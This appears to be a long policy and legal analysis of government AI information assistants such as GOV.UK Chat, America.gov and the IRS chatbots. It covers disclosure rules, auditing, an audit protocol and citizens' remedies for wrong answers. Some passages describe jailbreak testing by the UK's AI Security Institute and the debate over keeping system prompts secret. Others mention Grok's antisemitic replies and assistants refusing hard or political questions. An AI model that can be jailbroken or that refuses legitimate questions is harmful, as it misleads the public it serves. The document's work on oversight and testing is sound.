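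Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers federal systems that make an administrative decision about someone or a related assessment. It applies whether the technology helps a human decide or replaces the human, so it is close to the test that Friedler prefers. Departments must complete a published questionnaire that scores a system's likely impact from level I to level IV. Higher levels have stricter requirements for review, explanation and human involvement.

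Canada's directive does not cover an assistant that only explains tax rules, because the assistant makes no decision or assessment. The directive's broader decision test therefore leaves the same gap. Separate guidance on generative AI advises departments to tell people when they are dealing with an AI tool, but the directive's testing and monitoring duties don't apply.

In the UK, central government departments must publish a record for any algorithmic tool that significantly influences a decision affecting the public or that interacts directly with the public. GOV.UK Chat meets the second condition, so DSIT published a record explaining how the assistant works. The requirement is government policy rather than a statute, and it doesn't cover local councils, though they can publish records voluntarily.

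The record requires a department to describe its testing but doesn't set a pass mark. Where a chatbot answers too quickly for a person to check each reply, government guidance advises teams to test it fully before launch and check it regularly afterwards. The Government Digital Service did both. A department that did neither would be ignoring guidance, and a member of the public would find that hard to challenge.

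Texas has the simplest rule. Since 1 January 2026, state, city and county agencies that offer an AI system meant to interact with consumers have had to tell them, before or during the interaction, that they are dealing with AI. This applies even when it is obvious that the system is AI, so the Texas rule leaves less room for argument than the European one.

But the Texas law defines a consumer as a state resident acting in a personal or household capacity, not a commercial one. A city chatbot must therefore give the notice to a tenant who asks about repairs, but apparently not to a food van owner who asks about a licence, although she could be fined for following a wrong answer. A chatbot like New York's, which advises businesses, could have launched in Texas without any notice.

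The table applies these rules to an assistant that only gives information. The strictest rules on testing and monitoring apply only when a decision is involved, so they don't cover it. The rules that cover it apply because it deals with the public, and they mostly require notices. A notice tells the food van owner that software wrote the reply, but it doesn't make the reply any more likely to mention the licence needed to sell hot food after 11pm.

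| Regime | Tested before launch? | Disclosed? | Monitored after launch? | Human contact? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal agencies (M-25-21) | Encouraged for AI that agencies buy | Listed in a public inventory; no notice to users required | Encouraged for AI that agencies buy | Not required |
| European Union (AI Act) | Not required | Notice required unless obvious | Not required | Not required |
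| Finland (digital services law) | No set test | Notice required | No set duty | Required |
| Canada (directive on automated decisions) | Not required | Guidance only | Not required | Not required |
| UK central government (transparency records and guidance) | Guidance only | Public record required | Guidance only | Not required |
| Texas (2026 AI law) | Not required | Notice required for consumers, even if obvious | Not required | Not required |

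## Who audits the assistants, and what can auditors see?

Few rules require anyone to test an assistant that only gives information, so most audits are voluntary. Auditors who can see the whole system usually work for the body that runs it, while independent auditors often see only the assistant's replies.

### Testers on the inside

The operator's own testers see nearly everything. GOV.UK Chat's team can read users' conversations and the details of each model response, and compare both with its own reference answers. The team also decides what to publish. It has released its six criteria and an overall accuracy figure but not its test questions, according to the transparency record that the Government Digital Service filed in October 2025. The Service also wrote in the record that the assistant was "beating industry standards", but did not name the standards or give a score. Operators can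 overstate their accuracy without meaning to, as New York's technology office did when it left some questions out of its accuracy figure.

A reviewer elsewhere in the same agency has less reason to be lenient. In the US, M-25-21 requires an independent review only for high-impact systems. In the UK, Baroness Lloyd of Effra told the House of Lords in March 2026 that the government judged GOV.UK Chat partly through "independent evaluation". She did not name the evaluator in her answer, which is reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

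The vendor knows the model best but may know little about the assistant built on it. Anthropic, which makes GOV.UK Chat's model, gave the team advice and engineering support. The model runs in the government's own cloud account, though, and Anthropic can't see the questions or the answers. This protects users, but it also means Anthropic wouldn't notice if the assistant kept giving wrong answers about capital gains tax.

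Central testing of models has the same limitation. FedScoop's *USAi tool lets agencies test for AI biases, GSA official says* (2025) describes a service that lets US federal staff try models from several companies. Before adding a model, the GSA tests it for hate speech, for how well it answers questions and for resistance to attack. It also gives agencies bias scores, but by design it cannot see how their staff use the models. Tests of the model alone can't find the many errors that come from the search, instructions and pages an agency adds later. The GSA also runs America.gov, so it could run the same bias tests on the finished site and publish the scores.

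### The UK's state testing body

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is the British government's specialist team for testing advanced AI. The Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat understanding and addressing jailbreaking in our generative AI experiment* (2024) describes how the team, then called the AI Safety Institute, began helping with GOV.UK Chat's safeguards. Its main task was to find out whether people could jailbreak the assistant, that is, trick it into producing something its rules forbid.

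The 2025 transparency record sums up AISI's tests and a separate security check in one sentence. Both found that the assistant was resilient overall but that nobody could guarantee every attack would fail. The Government Digital Service also worked with AISI on safety checks before the 2026 launch, but its announcement gives no results.

Ordinary users also made 508 jailbreak attempts across the two public pilots, and the guardrails stopped them all, according to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat, an AI assistant for government* (2026). If future attempts were like these, fewer than about 0.6% would succeed, with 95% confidence. But skilled attackers may succeed more often, and the count includes only the attempts that the operator noticed.

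Jailbreak tests also don't measure accuracy. The tax advisers who asked about giving a house to a sister got a wrong answer without using any tricks. AISI is independent of the Government Digital Service, which built the assistant, but both belong to DSIT, so AISI is not independent of the minister who launched it.

### Inspectors general and audit offices

A US inspector general works inside a department but also reports to Congress, and has a legal right to the department's records. In March 2025, TIGTA, the inspector general for tax, tested the IRS chatbot for people who owe money. Its auditors followed 206 routes through the chatbot's menus and found 29 replies that needed improving, some because of broken links, according to TIGTA's *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026). They also typed in 53 keywords or questions, and the chatbot failed to recognise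 44 of them or gave too little help. "Debit Card" brought back only the opening menu, and some terms produced computer code. The Spanish version had no box for typing questions.

Anyone with a browser could have found those faults, but other findings depended on access to records and officials. IRS officials had linked a fall in phone demand to the chatbots, but TIGTA found that they had no analysis to support this. At the end of a session, the chatbot asked users two questions and told them that the agency was collecting their feedback to improve the service, but officials told the auditors that nobody collected or reviewed the responses. The IRS's statistics on live chat with staff were so unreliable that one employee appeared to be handling 603 conversations at once, although the system allows only three.

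The IRS agreed with all nine recommendations and reported that it had fixed the broken links and inadequate replies. But TIGTA published the audit 15 months after the tests. That delay matters less for this chatbot, which selects prewritten replies, than it would for an assistant that runs on an LLM. Such an assistant could go through several models in 15 months, and the audit would then describe a system that no longer existed.

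Inspectors general can also audit a service thoroughly without checking its answers. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked for an audit of Social Security's phone line, which now has a bot that answers 74 frequently asked questions. Automation handled almost 2.9 million calls a month in the 2025 financial year, up from about 300,000 the year before. The agency's inspector general recalculated its phone statistics and found them accurate (SSA OIG, *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics*, 2025). The auditors did not audit the new phone platform or report whether the bot's answers were right. The agency counts callers as "served" if automation handled the call, so the total might include someone who hung up after a useless canned answer. Callers who deal only with automation don't get the survey at the end of the call.

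National audit offices report to the legislature and are harder for a government to pressure. In the US, GAO has a framework of 31 practices for agencies that use AI, grouped under governance, data, performance and monitoring. One practice is to assess a system's performance against defined metrics, but the agency chooses the metrics. GAO also can't force an agency to act on its findings. According to *Veterans Affairs* (Harris, 2025), the Department of Veterans Affairs had yet to carry out 26 of GAO's recommendations on managing IT, and another from 2023 on completing its AI inventory.

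Unannounced tests, which auditors already use on human services, would also suit assistants. *TIGTA Made 91 Surprise Visits to IRS Taxpayer Assistance Centers* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that TIGTA's staff didn't get full assistance on 30 of 91 unannounced visits to IRS walk-in centres during the 2025 filing season. Canada's auditors ran similar tests by phone. Testing an assistant this way needs no travel or waiting on hold, so an audit office could do it every week.

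Politics could still interfere with audits. A president can dismiss inspectors general, and Trump dismissed more than a dozen in January 2025. An inspector general who investigated why America.gov stopped naming the winner of the 2020 election would know they could be dismissed.

### Legislators and outsiders

Legislators can ask questions that the press can't make officials answer, but they don't always learn much. In July 2025 a group of US lawmakers wrote to the GSA about AI.gov, a platform it was reportedly building for federal agencies. Their letter, published by the Office of Senator Schatz (2025), asked what the agency would do about bias, monitoring and regression testing (rerunning old tests after a change to make sure nothing broke), and gave it six days to reply. Such a letter has no legal force, though a congressional committee can issue a subpoena if its majority agrees. In the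 UK, the question in the House of Lords got an answer in two weeks, but without an accuracy figure.

Journalists, charities and academics can publish within days, as The Markup and the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group showed, but they can see only the assistants' replies. Freedom of information laws are of limited help in getting chat records. DSIT refused a request for a minister's full ChatGPT history because extracting it would have taken more than 24 hours of staff time, the legal limit. A request for the public's conversations with an assistant would be far larger and would also raise privacy objections.

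| Auditor | What it sees | What it can demand | What it usually publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's own testers | Everything, including logs | Anything their own team holds | Headline figures |
| Reviewer elsewhere in the agency | What the team provides | Depends on the agency | Little or nothing |
| Vendor | The model, but not always the conversations | What the contract allows | Tests of the model |
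| AISI | What the operator invites it to test | Nothing, by law | Very little about GOV.UK Chat |
| Inspector general | Agency records and the replies | Agency records, and company records by subpoena | Full reports, often slowly |
| National audit office | Agency records and the replies | Agency records | Full reports, often slowly |
| Legislators | What officials tell them | Testimony and documents, through a committee | Letters, answers and hearings |
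| Journalists, charities, academics | The replies | Public records, with limits | Findings, often within days |

### The records that would explain America.gov

Outsiders lack the records needed to explain why America.gov's answers changed. The experts who spoke to Lotz could list possible causes for the refusals but had no way to choose between them. Each cause would have left evidence in a different record. A dated history of the system prompt and filters would show any edit, and the model's name, stored with each reply, would show whether Gemini answered while Grok refused. A marker on cached answers would distinguish old copies from new replies, and the question logs would show whether refusals came at a steady rate all day or jumped around noon.

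None of these records is public. The GSA's inspector general could ask for all four, provided that the agency kept them.

GOV.UK Chat discloses more. Its transparency record gives the exact model version, a May 2025 release of Claude Sonnet 4. But in June 2026, after the service had opened to everyone with the app, the record still described a four-week test for at most 2,000 people. The developers built the system to allow switching to newer models, so readers of the record can't tell whether it still uses Claude Sonnet 4.

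Operators could easily fix much of this by printing a line under each reply with the date, the versions of the model and system prompt, and whether the reply came from a cache. Any user's screenshot would then contain most of what an auditor needs.

### An audit protocol

An auditor can learn a good deal even without these records, as long as the test is repeatable. A reasonable protocol would have five steps:

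1. Build a fixed bank of 400 questions, taken from real logs or helpline records where possible. Lawyers check the correct answers and note the place and date for which each one holds.
2. Add pairs of political questions that differ only in a name or party.
3. Ask each question in a new chat, from ordinary accounts in several places and on several dates, and save every reply with its links.
4. Have two people grade each reply for severity, without seeing each other's grades or knowing which version of the assistant wrote it.
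5. Run the whole bank again after every change to the model, system prompt, filters or search, and every three months anyway, because the law changes even when the software doesn't.

The auditor should publish half of the question bank so that people can dispute the reference answers, and keep the other half secret to test whether the assistant has really improved. The Government Digital Service rules out fixes aimed at particular queries, because every improvement has to work across all of GOV.UK's guidance, but another operator facing a bad headline might patch only the questions it knew about.

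For severity, four grades are probably enough:

| Grade | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Correct and complete | Gives the licence rule and the exception for late-night hot food |
| 1 | Incomplete, but harmless to this user | Leaves out pedlars when a van owner asks |
| 2 | Wrong, at a small cost | Gives the wrong opening hours |
| 3 | Dangerous: could cost someone a home, a benefit or a legal right, or lead to a fine | Tells a landlord that locking out a tenant is legal |

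Auditors should count refusals separately and note whether an official page had the answer. Otherwise an operator could improve its grades by having the assistant decline every hard question, much as New York's chatbot came to refuse questions about rubbish collection.

### How many questions are enough?

Suppose an assistant gets a share *p* of *n* questions right. If the questions are a random sample of what people ask, the 95% margin of error is about

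$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If an assistant answers 90% of 400 questions correctly, the margin of error is 2.9 percentage points, so its true accuracy is probably between 87% and 93%. With 100 questions, the margin is 5.9 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions. If an auditor splits the 400 questions evenly across eight topics, each topic gets only 50 questions and a margin of about 8 points, which is too wide to tell topics the assistant handles well from those it handles moderately well. Asking 40 questions ten times each gives less information than asking 400 different questions, because the ten replies to one question tend to be right or wrong together.

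Dangerous answers are rarer, so they need a different calculation. If 1% of an assistant's answers are dangerous, the chance of finding none in *n* answers is 0.99 to the power *n*. For 100 answers that is 37%, so a small test can easily miss them. The chance falls below 5% at 299 answers, so an auditor who checks about 300 and finds no dangerous ones can be 95% confident that the rate is under 1%. If the auditor finds one dangerous answer, the same confidence requires 473 answers.

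Even a 1% rate of dangerous answers might be too high. DSIT thinks the assistant could take roughly 50,000 questions a day off busy call centres, and at that volume a 1% rate would mean up to 500 dangerous answers daily. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 test answers, none of them dangerous. It would take less work to concentrate the extra questions on evictions, benefit deadlines and penalties, where dangerous answers are most likely.

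For the political pairs, about ten attempts at each question will usually reveal a gap as wide as 95% versus 40%. Reliably detecting a gap of 95% versus 80% takes about 75 attempts at each. Caching slows the test, because with a two-hour cache like America.gov's, ten attempts in one hour could all return the same stored reply. Spacing 75 attempts two hours apart takes more than six days. Varying the wording might avoid the cache, but the test would then also measure the effect of wording.

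Comparing two versions of an assistant is easier, because the auditor can ask both the same questions and look only at the answers whose grades changed. Suppose that after a change of model, 30 of the 400 answers go from right to wrong and 12 go from wrong to right. If the new model were no worse, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The operator should go back to the old model until it finds the cause.

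None of this is expensive. If each grader takes ten minutes per reply, two graders can each grade all 400 replies in about 133 hours in total, less than two working weeks per grader. On later runs, an LLM could pick out the replies whose meaning had changed, and the lawyers could regrade only those and a random sample of the rest.

### Should operators publish their system prompts?

GOV.UK Chat's developers considered publishing everything but decided against it. According to their design note, *Open sourcing GOV.UK Chat*, jailbreak testing showed that having the prompts would give a malicious person "a significant advantage" in making the system misbehave. This is better evidence than the usual appeal to security because the team had run attacks, though the note doesn't measure the advantage.

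GOV.UK Chat reads public pages and can't open anyone's records, so a successful jailbreak would mostly just embarrass the government. Keeping the prompt secret also has a drawback, because it can contain a badly worded rule or a political instruction that the public would have no way to find out about. The case for secrecy is stronger once an assistant can file applications or look up accounts, because an attacker could then do real damage.

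Commercial experience suggests that publishing system prompts is workable. Anthropic has published those of its Claude apps since 2024. Elon Musk's xAI was publishing Grok's by July 2025, when the chatbot began producing antisemitic and pro-Hitler replies. FedScoop reported that the replies followed a new instruction to "not shy away" from certain claims, and that xAI later removed it. Reporters could find the instruction because the prompt was public. Grok is now one of the two models behind America.gov, whose system prompt is secret.

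A compromise would address most of the British developers' concerns. The operator could publish the instructions that set policy, such as which subjects to refuse, which sources to prefer and how to treat contested claims. It could withhold the lines that defend against attacks and give the full text to an audit office. For each version, it could also publish the time of the change and a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the text. Altering a single character would change the hash, but the hash would not reveal the wording. If America.gov had published one for every version of its prompt and filters, anyone could have checked whether they changed around noon on launch day, and an auditor could later have confirmed which text was in force.

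### Keeping logs without exposing users

Logs are useful to auditors because they contain real questions, which make the best test questions, and because only logs can show how often a bad answer went out. They also contain things that people would not want officials to read. GOV.UK Chat checks for personal details by matching patterns, which would not catch "I was sacked when I told them I was pregnant". People also underestimate who can see what they type. Someone with a visa problem posted their name, passport number and application number in a public comment under the Government Digital Service's launch post. The numbers have since been blanked out.

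GOV.UK Chat stores conversations for 12 months and groups them by a code linked to the user's government sign-in. Clearing the history on a phone doesn't delete the copy on the server, according to the Government Digital Service's privacy notice for the 2025 test. Only AI team members with permission can read the logs. The notice also allows the service to share data where the law requires it, for example to prevent fraud. Someone who asks what happens if they forgot to declare some income may reasonably worry that their question will be shared, and may stop asking or use a commercial chatbot instead.

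Deleting chat logs quickly protects those users but can leave auditors without the records they need. TIGTA's fieldwork took about 13 months, so a 12-month limit would have meant deleting the oldest logs before the auditors finished. The IRS vendor's system supplied only 18 months of statistics, so the auditors could not see earlier data. The GSA lists inspector general audits among the uses of agencies' chat logs from its USAi service, but it deletes the logs automatically after a limited period.

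Auditors need the question, the passages that the search found, the reply and the version numbers, but they rarely need to know who asked. An operator could therefore keep the sign-in code for about 90 days, in case it has to contact people who received a dangerous answer, and keep the rest for two or three years. Some questions would still identify the person by mentioning a small employer or a rare illness. Auditors should therefore read a random sample of conversations on the operator's own secure system and publish only counts and rewritten examples.

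## What can a citizen do about a wrong answer?

Suppose the food van owner lives in the US and also draws a disability pension from an earlier federal job. She asks a government assistant whether opening late all summer would affect her pension. It replies that she would lose the pension only if she earned too much two years in a row, but Congress had already tightened that rule to one year. It doesn't mention that the city requires a permit to sell food at night, and it tells her she can deduct a cost that isn't deductible. A year later, the pension office has stopped her payments for six months, the city has fined her, and the IRS has added a penalty to her tax bill.

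She has a screenshot of each reply and can appeal each of these decisions in the ordinary way, but the officials applied the rules correctly. The right to human review in M-25-21 doesn't help her either, because it covers decisions that AI makes or shapes, and here the AI only gave her information.

### The lost pension

The pension part of this story really happened to Charles Richmond, except that he got his answer from a personnel specialist instead of an AI assistant. Richmond, a civilian welder for the Navy, had retired because of poor eyesight and drove a school bus part-time. In 1986 he had the chance to work overtime, so he asked the Navy how much he could earn without losing his disability pension. The specialist told him the two-year rule and gave him an official form that set it out. The form was correct in 1981, but Congress changed the rule in 1982. Richmond earned $19,936 that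 year, up from an average of $12,494, and lost $3,993 in pension payments.

In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), Richmond based his claim on estoppel, a legal doctrine that can stop a party from going back on a statement someone relied on. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against him, seven to two. Under the Constitution, money can leave the Treasury only when Congress has authorised the payment by law. Congress had authorised pensions only for people who stayed under an earnings limit, so no court could order the government to pay Richmond, however unfair that was.

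Justice Kennedy, who wrote the main opinion, worried that under the opposite rule, an administration that disliked a benefit cut could have its staff tell people that the cut didn't apply to them. The courts would then have to enforce the advice. This worry is more serious for an assistant than it was for clerks, because misleading the public through clerks takes the cooperation of thousands of people, while an operator could do it by adding one line to a system prompt.

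Kennedy also pointed out that Congress lets people sue the federal government for many kinds of harm its employees cause, but not for misrepresentation. Richmond's claim was in effect a misrepresentation claim. The van owner can't sue for negligent advice either, though a customer of a private company often could.

Justice Stevens agreed that Richmond should lose but called the constitutional argument a "red herring". He argued that Congress had already set aside money for these pensions and that the dispute was only about the rules for paying it out. He imagined a disabled serviceman who lost his pension permanently by joining the reserves, after officials had promised that joining wouldn't affect it. Stevens doubted that his colleagues would apply their rule to that man.

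The U.S. Supreme Court had already been strict in 1947, in the insurance case *Federal Crop Ins. Corporation v. Merrill*. Farmers in Idaho told the local agents of a government insurer that they were planting 460 acres of spring wheat, 400 of them on land already sown with winter wheat. The agents assured them that the whole crop was insurable. Drought destroyed most of it that July, and the insurer refused to pay because its regulations excluded reseeded land. It had published those regulations in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, seven weeks before the farmers applied.

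A jury awarded the farmers their full loss, and Idaho's highest court agreed, reasoning that a private insurer would have had to pay. The Supreme Court reversed the ruling by five votes to four. The majority accepted that the farmers had reasonably believed the agents, but held that published regulations bind everyone, including people who have never heard of them. Justice Jackson wrote in dissent that a farmer who tried to keep up with the Federal Register "would never get time to plant any crops".

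A government assistant is meant to spare people that reading. Under *Merrill*, though, the published rule still binds someone who trusted the summary.

The van owner also faces an obstacle if the agency that runs the assistant is not the one whose rules it explains. The board that first heard Richmond's case noted that he had asked the Navy and not the pension agency, which presumably would have told him about the change. This was harsh, since the outdated form came from the pension agency. Officials could often make the same argument about answers from America.gov, because the GSA runs the site and most of the rules it explains belong to other agencies.

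The Supreme Court did not rule out estoppel against the government entirely. But by 1990 it had overturned every lower-court finding of estoppel it had reviewed, and agencies have followed its rulings. In 2000, for example, OPM cited *Richmond* when it denied a federal employee's claim over restored annual leave, although the employee said official advice had been wrong.

Congress can help where courts can't. It sometimes passes a private law for one person or a small group, as it did for servicemen who joined the wrong retirement plan on bad advice. In 1989 it also passed a general rule for Social Security. If someone doesn't apply for a benefit because the agency's staff misinformed them, the agency treats them as having applied on the day they got the wrong information, or on the day they became eligible if that was later. But the statute refers to misinformation from "any officer or employee",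 and Congress wrote it long before the agency put an AI bot on its phone line. Someone misinformed by the bot would have to argue that its replies count as an employee's.

### The fine

The van owner has a better chance with the fine, because she isn't asking for public money. Justice White made this distinction in a separate opinion in *Richmond*. Officials would have had to break a statute to pay Richmond, but they already have discretion to drop a prosecution. White contrasted Richmond's claim with a 1973 case in which the court let a company accused of polluting a river argue that official regulations had misled it.

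American criminal courts also recognise a defence for people who reasonably relied on an official's assurance that their conduct was legal. In *Raley v. Ohio* (1959), a state commission told witnesses that they could refuse to answer questions, and the state then prosecuted them for refusing. The Supreme Court threw out the convictions of witnesses who had relied on that advice.

The van owner's case has two weak points. City permit fines are often civil penalties, to which this defence may not apply. Courts also generally expect the advice to come from the government that is prosecuting. If she asked a federal assistant about a city permit, the city can reply that it never advised her. She would have a stronger case if she had asked the city's own chatbot, as New York business owners did when MyCity told them they could refuse cash.

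### The tax penalty

A US statute requires the IRS to cancel a tax penalty that results from its own wrong written advice, if certain conditions are met. *Request for Abatement of Penalties* (2000), a memo by IRS lawyers, sets out those conditions. The taxpayer still owes the tax itself. The table applies the conditions to a reply from an AI assistant.

| Condition | Would a chat reply meet it? |
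|---|---|
| The taxpayer made a specific request in writing | Probably, since she typed a question |
| She gave adequate and accurate information | Only if she knew which facts mattered or the assistant asked for them |
| The advice applied tax law to her facts and reached a conclusion | Only if the assistant went beyond general information |
| She reasonably relied on it | Less likely if the page told her to check the answer |
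| An IRS officer or employee gave it | Probably not |

The lawyers read these conditions strictly. A revenue officer had promised several taxpayers that he would cancel their penalties if they paid their tax, and had put some of the promises in writing. The lawyers concluded that the statute didn't cover any of these promises. The taxpayers had not made written requests for advice, the officer had not applied tax law to facts that they submitted, and he made the promises after they had incurred the penalties.

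The last condition in the table is the hardest for an assistant to meet. The IRS (1990) limited the relief in its regulations to advice from an officer or employee acting in an official capacity. The van owner could argue that the assistant's replies count as advice from IRS staff, because staff chose its sources and wrote its instructions. This argument works best for a chatbot that picks from replies that staff wrote in advance. The IRS's chatbots worked this way in 2024, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service (2024), an independent office within the agency. But prewritten replies are usually too general to apply the law to anyone's facts, so a chatbot that uses them is likely to fail a different condition. An LLM can apply the law to a person's facts, but it is likely to fail the last condition because no employee wrote its reply. If the van owner used America.gov, the reply didn't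 even come from the IRS.

She might do better to argue that she had reasonable cause and acted in good faith, which is a defence to many tax penalties. Examiners decide this case by case, according to the IRS's *Reasonable Cause and Good Faith*, a draft guide for its staff. They consider the taxpayer's experience and education, and whether she was as careful as a reasonably prudent person would be. A first-time trader who asked an official assistant has a decent case, while an accountant who did the same has a poor one. Examiners could answer that the Taxpayer Advocate Service has told people not to rely solely on AI for tax advice, though that warning was mainly about assistants offered by tax preparation companies.

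The IRS already gives more protection to people who rely on its web pages. In October 2021 it announced that people who relied on its published FAQs reasonably and in good faith would not face penalties that allow a reasonable cause defence, even if the agency later changed the answer. It could extend this policy to its chatbots. For now, a taxpayer who wants an answer that the agency will stand behind has to request a letter ruling, a formal written decision that applies the law to that taxpayer's facts. The IRS staff manual describes the procedure in *32.3.1 Forms of Advice*. A ruling usually costs thousands of dollars, far more than a van owner would pay to find out about one deduction.

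### Asking for a correction

The van owner could also try to stop the assistant from misleading anyone else. The Information Quality Act of 2000 lets "affected parties" file a request for correction, a formal demand that a federal agency correct information it has published. Her lost pension should make her an affected party. She would need to show that the information does not meet the official standards, for example because it is inaccurate.

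OMB's *Improving Implementation of the Information Quality Act* (2019) gives an agency 120 days to respond to a request, unless the requester agrees to wait longer. The agency must answer each argument about the quality of the data. If the requester appeals, different staff must review the case, and they should be senior enough to disagree with the colleagues who wrote the first reply. OMB tightened these rules because agencies had often extended their own deadlines and taken a year or more to reply.

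Even 120 days is too long for a chatbot error. Someone who asked in May about opening late that summer would get the agency's response in September, and meanwhile an assistant used by thousands of people a day would keep repeating the mistake. The person also receives no money for a correction.

ACUS's *Information Quality Act* reports that attempts to have judges review an agency's refusal to correct information have been "uniformly unsuccessful". In one early case, *Salt Institute v. Leavitt* (2006), an appeals court held that the act gives nobody a personal right to accurate information. Other courts have ruled that corrections are at the agency's discretion, or that a refusal isn't a final action that a court can review.

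The process was also built for a different kind of dispute, in which people challenge technical information that underlies policy, according to OMB's *Information Quality Act of 2000* (2025), a review of two decades of requests. Large regulatory agencies received a high proportion of the requests. OMB doesn't count simple fixes to web pages as requests under the act, so an agency might treat the van owner's complaint as a simple fix, which could get her a quicker answer.

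It is also unclear whether the act covers a chatbot's reply. The act applies to information that an agency "disseminates". OMB defines dissemination as distribution to the public that the agency starts or sponsors, excluding "correspondence with individuals or persons". A private reply to one person's question looks a lot like correspondence. In a footnote to the 2019 memo, OMB applied its guidelines to AI, but only to AI that agencies use to create information they disseminate, so the footnote doesn't settle the question.

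The better argument is that an assistant open to everyone is a publication that people read one question at a time. The agency sponsors it, advertises it and gives much the same reply to everyone who asks the same thing. Caching strengthens this argument, because a site like America.gov may store one reply and show it to many people. Courts seem unlikely to decide the point, given how these cases have gone.

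The van owner can avoid the problem if the error came from an official page, since a web page is plainly disseminated. When several agencies contribute to one product, OMB makes each responsible for the information it supplied, so she would write to the agency whose page was out of date. But if the page was right and the model misstated it, no contributing agency made the mistake, and she would have to complain to the GSA about a sentence the assistant may never produce again.

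### The same mistake in Canada, Australia and the UK

People misled by a company's chatbot can get a much better result. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims ruling by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, concerned Jake Moffatt, who had asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother's death. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. Air Canada's policy did not allow claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay.

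The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. The airline owed its customer a duty of care, it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer and lost money. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". He wrote that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

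The chatbot's reply had linked to a page with the correct policy, but Rivers still held the airline liable. He saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. Air Canada had to pay interest, fees and C$650.88 in damages, the difference between what Moffatt paid and the reduced fares. The ruling doesn't bind other courts. A public body would also argue that it isn't selling anything and so has no comparable duty to the van owner.

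In Australia, a taxpayer lost his case even though he had an official letter. Joseph Pintarich owed about A$821,000 in tax and A$335,000 in interest charges, and had asked the tax office to cancel the interest. An officer entered some details into a computer template and sent the resulting letter without reading it. The letter stated that the office would accept a lump sum of A$839,115, including interest. Pintarich relied on the letter, borrowed from his bank and paid on time. The tax office then told him the letter was a mistake and he still owed most of the interest.

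In the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), all three judges agreed that Pintarich's reading of the letter was the natural one, but he lost two to one. The majority held that a decision requires someone to reach a conclusion by a mental process and then express it. The officer had never considered the interest, so the letter was not a decision about it. The judges also refused to let Pintarich argue estoppel because he had not raised it at trial.

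Justice Kerr, who dissented, thought that officials should not be able to disown a letter because it differed from what they meant. He also warned that decisions without human thought were "rapidly becoming unexceptional". *Automated ATO ‘decision’ letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails* (Campbell, 2018) reports that Australia's highest court refused to hear an appeal that October. A senior tax official privately saw the problem too, and the official's description of the refusal became the title of the journal article *‘It is a bad look’*.

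The majority expected such cases to be rare. LLMs could make them routine, because no official reaches any conclusion before the model generates a reply that someone owes nothing. Under the majority's reasoning, even a clear reply of this kind would not be a decision unless a statute made it one. Some Australian statutes already treat a computer program's decision as the agency's own.

British law looks more promising, because courts can hold a public body to a promise under the doctrine of legitimate expectation. In 1999 the Court of Appeal held a health authority to its promise that Pamela Coughlan, a severely disabled woman, could live in a particular home for as long as she chose. An earlier tax case had allowed taxpayers to rely on an official's statement only if they had disclosed all the relevant facts and the statement was clear and unqualified.

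A reply from GOV.UK Chat would often fail on both counts, because users don't know which facts matter and the app tells them that answers may be wrong. Courts also generally won't make a public body act outside its legal powers, so a reply that misstated a benefit rule in an act of Parliament would not entitle anyone to the benefit. Such cases are slow and expensive, and the claimant must start one within three months. The van owner would have a better chance of contesting a fine. In 1997 judges stopped a London council from prosecuting a company for putting up advertisements without consent, because the council's planning officers had told the company that it didn't need consent. But that case may not help the van owner, because GOV.UK Chat belongs to central government and councils prosecute street traders.

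An ombudsman, an independent official who investigates complaints about public bodies, is the more realistic route. Complaining is free and doesn't require a lawyer, and the ombudsman can find fault with wrong information even when nobody broke the law. Complaints about councils go to a local government ombudsman, and those about government departments to a parliamentary one, traditionally through an MP. Ombudsmen can recommend compensation but can't enforce it. In March 2024 the parliamentary ombudsman found that the pensions department had been too slow to tell many women that their State Pension age was rising, and recommended payments of £1,000 to £2,950 each. That December the government apologised for the delay but refused to pay.

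### What does a disclaimer change?

Operators often treat a warning such as "answers may be wrong" as legal protection. How much it protects them depends on the remedy.

| Remedy | Effect of a general disclaimer |
|---|---|
| US claim for a benefit | Almost none, because the claim fails without one |
| US defence to a fine | Makes reliance look less reasonable |
| US tax penalty relief | Makes reliance look less reasonable, and supports the view that the reply was not advice |
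| US request for correction | Could take the reply outside the act, if it clearly marks the reply as something other than the agency's view |
| Claim against a company, as in *Moffatt* | Untested there, because Air Canada never produced the contract terms it relied on |
| Australian claim that a decision exists | None on the majority's reasoning, since no official decided anything |
| UK legitimate expectation | Probably fatal, because the statement must be unqualified |
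| UK ombudsman complaint | Relevant but not decisive |

So a disclaimer adds the least protection where the law already strongly protects the government. It mainly affects people with a decent case, such as a first-time trader asking the IRS to cancel a penalty. An operator that thinks most of its answers are right could accept responsibility for them and keep the warning for answers that depend on a fact the user hasn't stated. For example, the warning "This applies only if you stop serving by 11pm" would protect the operator against a claim from the van owner who trades until midnight.

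### Better remedies

An operator could do some of this without new legislation. The cheapest improvement is to **give users a saved copy of each conversation with a reference number**. Moffatt won largely because he had a screenshot, and people who don't take one have little evidence afterwards. The copy should contain the whole conversation, because an answer can only be judged against the facts the user gave. It should also list the date and the official pages the model used.

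A reference number also protects the operator, since anyone can fake a screenshot. The operator could store a cryptographic hash of the conversation under that number, so that officials can check a citizen's copy without keeping the text. Someone who later makes a claim would have to reveal what they asked, but that would be their choice.

A button that gets a human reply by a deadline would help more. The van owner could press it under the answer about her pension, and an official would have, say, five working days to confirm or correct the answer in writing. M-26-04's feedback channels collect reports of bias and don't guarantee a reply.

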